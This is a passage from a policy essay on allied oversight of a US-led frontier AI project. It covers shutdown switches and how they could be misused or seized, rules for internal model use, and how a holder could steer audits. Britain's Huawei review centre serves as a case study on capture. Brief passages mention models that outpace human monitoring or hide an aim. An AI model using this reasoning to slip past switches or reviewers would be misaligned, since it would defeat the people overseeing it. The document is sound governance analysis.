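American officials could object that a veto would help China catch up. The risk is real if allies can delay every step, but much smaller if they review a finished model while the holder is still testing it. Suppose the holder's tests take 30 days and allies receive the first results on day 10. A 14-day review would end on day 24 and cause no delay unless the allies objected. Forethought also hopes that pooled resources would give the project a large enough lead to slow down when necessary.

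A crisis could leave only minutes for a joint decision. British and American planners faced this problem with nuclear weapons, and the declassified *Aide Memoire* recommended procedures that would let the two governments decide within the expected period of radar warning. It also noted that ballistic missiles would shorten that period and require different arrangements. According to *A matter of joint decision*, successive prime ministers and presidents updated and reaffirmed the consultation procedures agreed in 1958, so they evidently thought joint decisions were worth keeping even when time was very short.

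An AI agreement could include an exception for emergencies. If a cyberattack hit hospitals, the holder might be free to use a new defensive model for 72 hours after notifying its allies, and then need their consent to continue. The exception should cover only defensive uses that the governments had already listed, because otherwise the holder could call any urgent project an emergency.

### Misuse of a shutdown switch

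Giving each of the nine founding countries its own shutdown switch protects them, but it also gives an attacker nine targets. Suppose each switch has a 1% chance per year of being misused by a hacker, a rogue official or a reckless leader. If these events are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown is 1 − 0.99^9, or about 8.6% a year. If a shutdown required two founders to act together, no country could stop the project alone, but the chance of at least two switches being misused in the same year would be only about 0.3%.

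Forethought doubts that the United States would accept switches over the whole project. It suggests instead that each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. A thief who took over the Dutch switch could destroy only the Dutch share. The Netherlands would have less power to stop a dangerous model, but the United States might be more willing to agree.

The holder could also seize the switch. American soldiers or engineers could disconnect a switch in Virginia, for example, so a switch on American soil works only as long as the United States allows it. Chips that need regular approval would be harder to defeat, because disconnecting the ally would stop the approvals. But a broken cable could then shut down models that hospitals relied on. A reserve of approvals lasting a few days would reduce that risk, but it would give a holder who broke the agreement those same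 days to find a way around the approval requirement.

### Use inside the project

Rules written for public releases could miss the most important decisions. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* warns that catastrophic risks could arise during training or internal use, for example if a model sped up AI research so much that people could no longer monitor it. Forethought's proposal would give founders a vote on when to deploy a model but does not specify whether deployment includes internal use. The holder could therefore argue that a model had never been deployed, even if its own staff had used it to design a successor.

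An agreement could close this gap by listing the internal events that need allied approval. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject the training of new models and any expansion of their permissions. The board would belong to a purely American project, but allies could ask for seats on it. They could also seek a separate right of consent before a new model began work on its successor or before the armed forces used it.

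Allies could not sensibly approve every internal change, since staff might adjust an AI agent's permissions several times a day. They would have to require consent only for a few major steps and use internal records to check that the holder had not taken one without asking. A holder could try to avoid review by dividing a major step into many small ones, so the agreement should also limit their combined effect.

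### If the United States leaves

The United States could join an arrangement while it needed its allies, then leave once it had a strong lead. A required notice period would give allies limited protection. Either government could end the Thor agreement on six months' notice once it had run for five years, but AI can advance a lot in six months, and a government that had decided to break its promises might not wait. Allies therefore need something the United States would lose by leaving.

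In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) argues that if Washington tried to block an allied AI project from buying American chips, allies could threaten to withhold Dutch lithography machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries joined, memory chips. The threat might also persuade Nvidia, which needs these supplies to stay in business, to lobby for the allies. But Leicht wants to use this leverage to protect a separate allied project costing about $500 billion. A coalition that used this leverage to secure chip purchases would have less left to bargain for a say over American models.

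*Sites and energy.* Belfield points to cheap and plentiful electricity in Canada, France and Scandinavia. A country that hosts a large data centre can cut off its power without cryptography, and a host can win a share in decisions, as Britain did with the American bases it hosted. Allies would give up most of this influence if they accepted Belfield's preference for clusters in the United States. The United States would find it harder to protect weights hosted abroad, but a site that held only chips for training or testing could still be valuable.

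Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. The eight allied founders' 15% share would be $150 billion, which is useful but probably replaceable. Their money would give them more influence if they paid it in stages and made each payment conditional on the United States having respected their rights.

Allies would also have to stay united. Leicht expects the United States to offer individual countries investment or exemptions from export controls in return for leaving a coalition. He also doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join one. Belfield notes that East Asian allies depend on the United States for defence against China. Forethought thinks the threats might not need to be very credible, because its plan leaves the United States in control of most decisions.

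British uranium was weak leverage partly because Britain could ship the stockpile once and then had little left to withhold. Lithography machines provide more lasting leverage because chipmakers need servicing, spare parts and new models for years. The Netherlands could make an export licence conditional on the continued right of consent, so that withdrawing the right would automatically interrupt supplies. But Washington could retaliate with tariffs or threaten to reduce its military support, and the allies most dependent on American protection would probably give way first.

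## Can oversight without technical access be meaningful?

If the weights and training methods stay in American hands, allied officials will get most of what they know about a model from the organisation that built it. Sceptics can argue that such oversight is worthless, or even worse than none. Defenders can reply that an ally can learn a good deal about how a model's holder behaves without understanding how the model works.

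### The case against

Whoever controls access decides what the reviewer sees, and so can present a flattering picture without lying. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. Developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information.

A reviewer who has never trained a frontier model may not know what information is missing. Suppose a Dutch official reads that a new model failed a set of hacking tests. A specialist would ask how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use and whether the testers had fine-tuned it first, but the official might accept the result without asking. The official also could not point to a standard that the holder had failed to meet, because there is still no shared understanding of what "sufficient"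 access means, as RUSI notes.

Secrecy can make even a good reviewer useless. If the reviewer is not allowed to share the findings with the minister responsible for hospitals, the minister learns only that the review is complete.

The holder can announce that five allied governments reviewed the model before its release, and many people will assume those governments consider it safe. If the model later causes harm, the governments will share the blame, and until then they will find it awkward to criticise a release their own officials examined. They may also spend less on their own defences. A sceptic would therefore advise an ally to turn down the invitation and spend the money on securing its hospitals.

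### The case for limited oversight

Many of an ally's questions are about the developer's conduct. Did the developer test the model before its staff began using it? How many customers can use the model without the usual safeguards? Did anyone object to the release, and who overruled them? An experienced auditor can investigate these questions using dates, approvals and interviews, without knowing how the developer trained the model.

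Oversight also makes false statements riskier. A vague public assurance is hard to disprove, but if a company's executives have to sign a statement that no untested model was in use on 1 March, a former employee or a mismatched record could later prove it false. The company could then lose business in allied countries, and the agreement could provide for penalties. These risks will not deter a holder that is confident of never being caught, or a government that thinks the secret is worth a diplomatic row.

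With repeated visits, reviewers also learn what to ask. On a first visit, an official may not know that a company has a system for monitoring its internal AI agents. By the third, the official knows who runs it and which figures the company normally provides, and will notice if one is missing. The company may also get better at preparing for the questions it expects.

The danger of lending approval is easier to reduce than the others. Reviewers can refuse to call a model safe and instead publish what they checked, what they asked to check and what the holder refused. Such a list is much harder to present as an endorsement.

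### What a clean report is worth

How much a favourable report should reassure an ally depends on how likely the review was to find a problem if there was one. Suppose an ally thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a serious hazard its holder has not disclosed. The planned tests would detect such a hazard 80% of the time and falsely flag a harmless model 5% of the time.

Out of 1,000 models like this one, 200 would be hazardous and 800 harmless. The tests would miss 40 of the hazardous models and clear 760 of the harmless ones. A clean report would lower the chance of a hazard from 20% to 40 in 800, or 5%. But if the holder steered the review away from the most revealing tests, so that it detected only 20% of hazardous models, a clean report would lower the chance only to about 17%.

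| Out of 1,000 models | Tests detect 80% of hazards | Tests detect 20% of hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous models with a clean report | 40 | 160 |
| Harmless models with a clean report | 760 | 760 |
| Chance of a hazard after a clean report | 5% | 17% |
| Chance of a hazard after an alarm | 80% | 50% |

These invented figures show how a review can do harm. An ally that does not know about the selection will believe the chance is 5% when it should believe 17%, and may cancel preparations it still needs. Knowing about the selection would let the ally learn a little from the review and keep preparing.

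Oversight should be judged by how often it detects a hazard when one exists, so the holder's good record with harmless models is not enough. A holder that knows of a hazard has the strongest reason to steer the tests away from it. Repeating the same selected tests every three months would not help much, since they would probably miss the same hazard each time.

A test that the ally chooses helps more. Suppose the holder's tests find only 20% of hazards, and the ally adds one that would catch half of those they miss, again with a 5% false alarm rate. If neither the holder's tests nor the ally's finds a hazard, the chance that one exists falls to about 10%. The ally might not need access to the model's internals for such a test, since AISI showed from outputs alone that a model could break into a hardened network. The ally would find it much harder to design a test for a concealed aim.

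Clean reports also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when any of those assumptions no longer holds. A report on a model without internet access, for example, would expire the day the developer connected it.

### What silence reveals

A holder may also decline to show a result. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods. They found that if sellers can prove that quality at no cost, buyers should treat silence as a sign of low quality.

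Suppose holders have safety scores from 1 (worst) to 5, with each score equally common, and each holder can either prove its score or say nothing. If nobody disclosed, an ally would assume the average, 3, so holders with a 4 or 5 would reveal their scores. The average among the silent holders would then be 2, so holders with a 3 would disclose as well. That would lower the average to 1.5, and holders with a 2 would disclose too. Only holders with a 1 would stay silent, and everyone would know that a silent holder had the worst score.

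The argument holds only if disclosure is free and credible and the ally knows that the holder has a result to disclose. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that if investors are unsure whether a company's managers have any news, managers with bad news can stay silent and pass for managers with no news.

A legitimate security reason for silence has a similar effect. Suppose five holders with scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are free to disclose them, while security rules forbid another five with the same scores from disclosing anything. The free holders with 3, 4 and 5 will disclose, but those with 1 and 2 can stay silent because outsiders can't distinguish them from the five bound by the rules. The seven silent holders have an average score of about 2.6, so a holder with the worst score, 1, looks only slightly below the overall average of 3.

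Allies can infer more from a holder's silence when there are fewer innocent reasons for it. If security rules kept only one holder in ten from disclosing, the average score among the silent would be about 1.7, and holders with a 2 would do better to disclose. Allies can reduce the number of innocent reasons by agreeing beforehand which items are secret. They can also copy the chemical weapons treaty, under which a state that limits inspectors' access has a duty to offer another way of settling the concern. A holder that will not show its test transcripts may be protecting a secret, but that explanation becomes less convincing if it also refuses to let a specialist whom both sides accept read them on its premises.

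Ministers may still be reluctant to treat a friendly government's silence as an admission. A rule set in advance would let them act without accusing an ally. For example, the Netherlands could bar its hospitals from using any model whose hacking test results Dutch reviewers had not seen, whatever the reason.

### Britain's Huawei centre

Britain's experience with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, shows that reviewers can remain unsure even with deep technical access. In November 2010, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an arrangement with the British government. Its staff looked for security flaws in Huawei equipment used in British networks. They had the *source code*, the instructions programmers write that a company then builds into finished software.

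In 2014 the government added an oversight board. Its chair was a senior official from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and its deputy chair was a Huawei executive. The board published its first conclusions in *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* (2015), and issued another report each year from 2016 to 2021.

| Report | Overall finding | Matching the code to the deployed product |
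|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Risks to national security "sufficiently mitigated" | Centre developing tools |
| May 2016 | Sufficiently mitigated | Early work promising |
| July 2017 | Sufficiently mitigated | Two serious problems found |
| July 2018 | Only limited assurance | One product rebuilt consistently |
| March 2019 | Limited assurance, no material progress | Impractical at any useful scale |
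| September 2020, covering 2019 | Limited assurance, limited progress | Achieved for eight product builds |
| June 2021, covering 2020 | No overall improvement in software quality | Eight product builds met the test that year |

Matching was difficult because network equipment runs a *binary*, an executable file that engineers produce from the source code. If reviewers can repeat the conversion and get an equivalent binary, they know that the code they read is the code in use. Huawei's own engineers could not reliably produce the same binary twice, so the network could have contained a dangerous flaw that was not in the code the reviewers read.

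It also emerged in 2017 that Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only a subset of the code. The company sent everything again by December 2017, and the HCSEC Oversight Board noted that all the new packages contained more code than before. The early favourable findings were therefore probably stated with too much confidence, as a clean report would be if the tests missed more than the ally realised.

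The centre did a lot of good without being able to give full assurance, although a sceptic could fairly ask what reviewers could achieve without source code or its AI equivalent. In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British network operators. The following year it found critical flaws in broadband equipment, and the NCSC, the part of GCHQ that had taken over the work, required Huawei to rewrite the code responsible. Huawei fixed the flaws but introduced another major one in the process.

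Perhaps the centre's most important discovery was that Huawei managed its software so poorly that nobody could be sure what was in a given product. The NCSC attributed the defects to basic engineering failings rather than Chinese state interference. It considered the discoveries a sign that the arrangement was working, although its chief executive chaired the board and so was partly judging the board's own work.

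Allies reviewing AI would have an easier task in one respect, because they could match a tested model to a deployed one by comparing fingerprints, without rebuilding anything. But a match does not guarantee quality or security, as the HCSEC Oversight Board warned about its own test. Allies would have less leverage than Britain had over Huawei. Huawei wanted to sell to British operators and its equipment was in British buildings, whereas an American developer can keep its model in the United States and may need the British market much less.

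### Who employs and pays the reviewers

The centre's staff worked for the company whose products they examined. Parliament's intelligence committee had assumed that GCHQ ran the centre and was concerned to learn otherwise. The UK Government (2013) reproduced the committee's complaint that a "self-policing arrangement" was unlikely to provide enough assurance, or to be seen to provide it.

The national security adviser, Kim Darroch, reviewed the centre later that year and decided its staff should remain Huawei employees. According to the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), this was the best way to keep full access to the company's code and engineers. Huawei had confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have complicated access for outsiders. Darroch gave GCHQ the leading role in senior appointments and proposed the oversight board.

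An ally could face the same choice between independence and access. A British official seconded to an American developer might see far more than a visitor would, but would also depend on the developer for a desk, a login and colleagues' goodwill.

Huawei paid for the whole centre. Ernst & Young audited it every year, at the government's expense, and found no major concerns about its independence. In the first year, they did find that Huawei's British managers had been setting the staff's bonuses without the centre's managers seeing them first, and the centre's managers then began to check them. Ernst & Young did not assess the quality of the centre's technical work or whether the arrangement was sensible.

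The centre still depended on Huawei in smaller ways. In 2020 Huawei was late in delivering six of the nine pieces of hardware the centre had requested. The letter that gave the centre's director authority over budgets and staff expired that December, and Huawei was late in renewing it. The HCSEC Oversight Board found that the late deliveries had not harmed the centre's work, and reported that Huawei had since resolved the problem with the letter. The board was more worried about a contractual matter that had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined.

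Allied governments should pay their own reviewers, which they can easily afford. Brundage and colleagues, who focus mainly on private auditors, want auditors to disclose all their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient one. They also recommend a waiting period for people who move between the industry and its auditors, in either direction. A government institute should also disclose any free computing power or model access it receives.

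### Expertise and clearance

Finding qualified people could be harder than paying them. The Huawei centre required its staff to be British and to have the clearance that intelligence officers need, which usually took six months to obtain. Between April and December 2015 it received 359 applications, interviewed 29 people face to face and made 12 offers. Nine people accepted, but one withdrew before starting. Recruitment agencies put forward 67 applicants who did not meet the basic requirements for clearance. The centre still had only about 40 staff at the end of 2020.

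An AI institute would compete with American developers for the same specialists. It also cannot wait six months for clearance when a new model arrives, so it needs people cleared before it knows what they will examine. Smaller allies might do better to lend one specialist each to a joint team than to build their own institutes.

A long waiting period would shrink the pool further. The centre's director until 2015 had worked at GCHQ for 40 years before joining Huawei, so a strict rule on moves from government to industry could have excluded him. A sensible compromise would be to bar a developer's recent employees from reviewing it, but let them review its competitors.

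Trade restrictions on a company can also affect reviewers who work inside it. When the United States put Huawei's British arm on a trade blacklist in 2019, the listing also covered the review centre, which was part of that company. This delayed some of the tools and equipment the centre needed. In November 2020, Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a separate company to keep it running.

### What reviewers may tell ministers and parliaments

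The Huawei centre had unusually strong reporting rights. From 2012 it sent each finding to the British authorities, the affected network operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to threaten the country, the centre could delay giving Huawei the full details while Britain protected itself, as it did in 2019.

An American developer would probably reject, with some justification, a right to delay telling it about a flaw. The developer can fix a model on its own servers for every user at once, so withholding the flaw would usually prolong the danger. The right to tell one's own government at the same time as the developer is more important and much easier to defend.

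The oversight board reported every year to the national security adviser, who passed copies to senior ministers and to Parliament's intelligence committee. It also published its reports, and because the members agreed each year that they did not need a confidential annex, the public could read the same analysis as the ministers. Reports on frontier AI would have to leave out more, particularly ways around a model's safeguards, so an agreement should specify what each audience is entitled to hear, as in the illustrative rules below.

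| Audience | What reviewers may always report |
|---|---|
| Ministers | Their conclusions, how confident they are and what the country should prepare for |
| Named cyber defenders | The technical details needed to protect national systems |
| A parliamentary security committee | Which checks the holder refused or cut short, and why |
| The public | What the reviewers examined, and whether missing evidence affects their conclusions |

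These reports don't need to contain training methods. The holder could have two days to point out secrets and factual errors in a draft, but should have no power to change the conclusions. METR was able to say publicly that Anthropic had redacted important evidence from its assessment, and allied reviewers should have at least that right.

### The risk of capture

*Capture* happens when reviewers come to serve the interests of the organisation they review, and it doesn't require bribery. An institute that fears losing access may soften a criticism, and an official who hopes to work for a developer may avoid making enemies there. People who share an office for months also tend to give each other the benefit of the doubt.

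The Huawei oversight board was at obvious risk of capture because company executives sat on it and it normally worked by consensus. Its members still agreed unanimously on reports that were very critical of Huawei. One likely reason is that GCHQ could make the final decision when members disagreed, so the company could not block a finding by refusing to agree. Allies could likewise invite a developer to comment on a review while keeping the final decision themselves.

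Reviewers can also come to serve their own government's wider interests. A British minister negotiating a trade deal with Washington might not welcome a report that an American model is dangerous. A fixed publication date would make such a report harder to suppress, and so would giving the institute's director the right to speak to the parliamentary committee without a minister's permission. RUSI is more concerned about the capture of developers, because each one currently negotiates access alone and governments can pressure it. It argues that a shared standard would give companies more political weight to resist.

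Someone also has to check the reviewers. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Allied governments could start with something simpler. Canadian specialists could repeat one in every five British reviews using the same evidence, and British specialists could do the same for Canadian reviews. If the second team kept finding problems that the first had missed, ministers would know to trust the first team's clean reports less.
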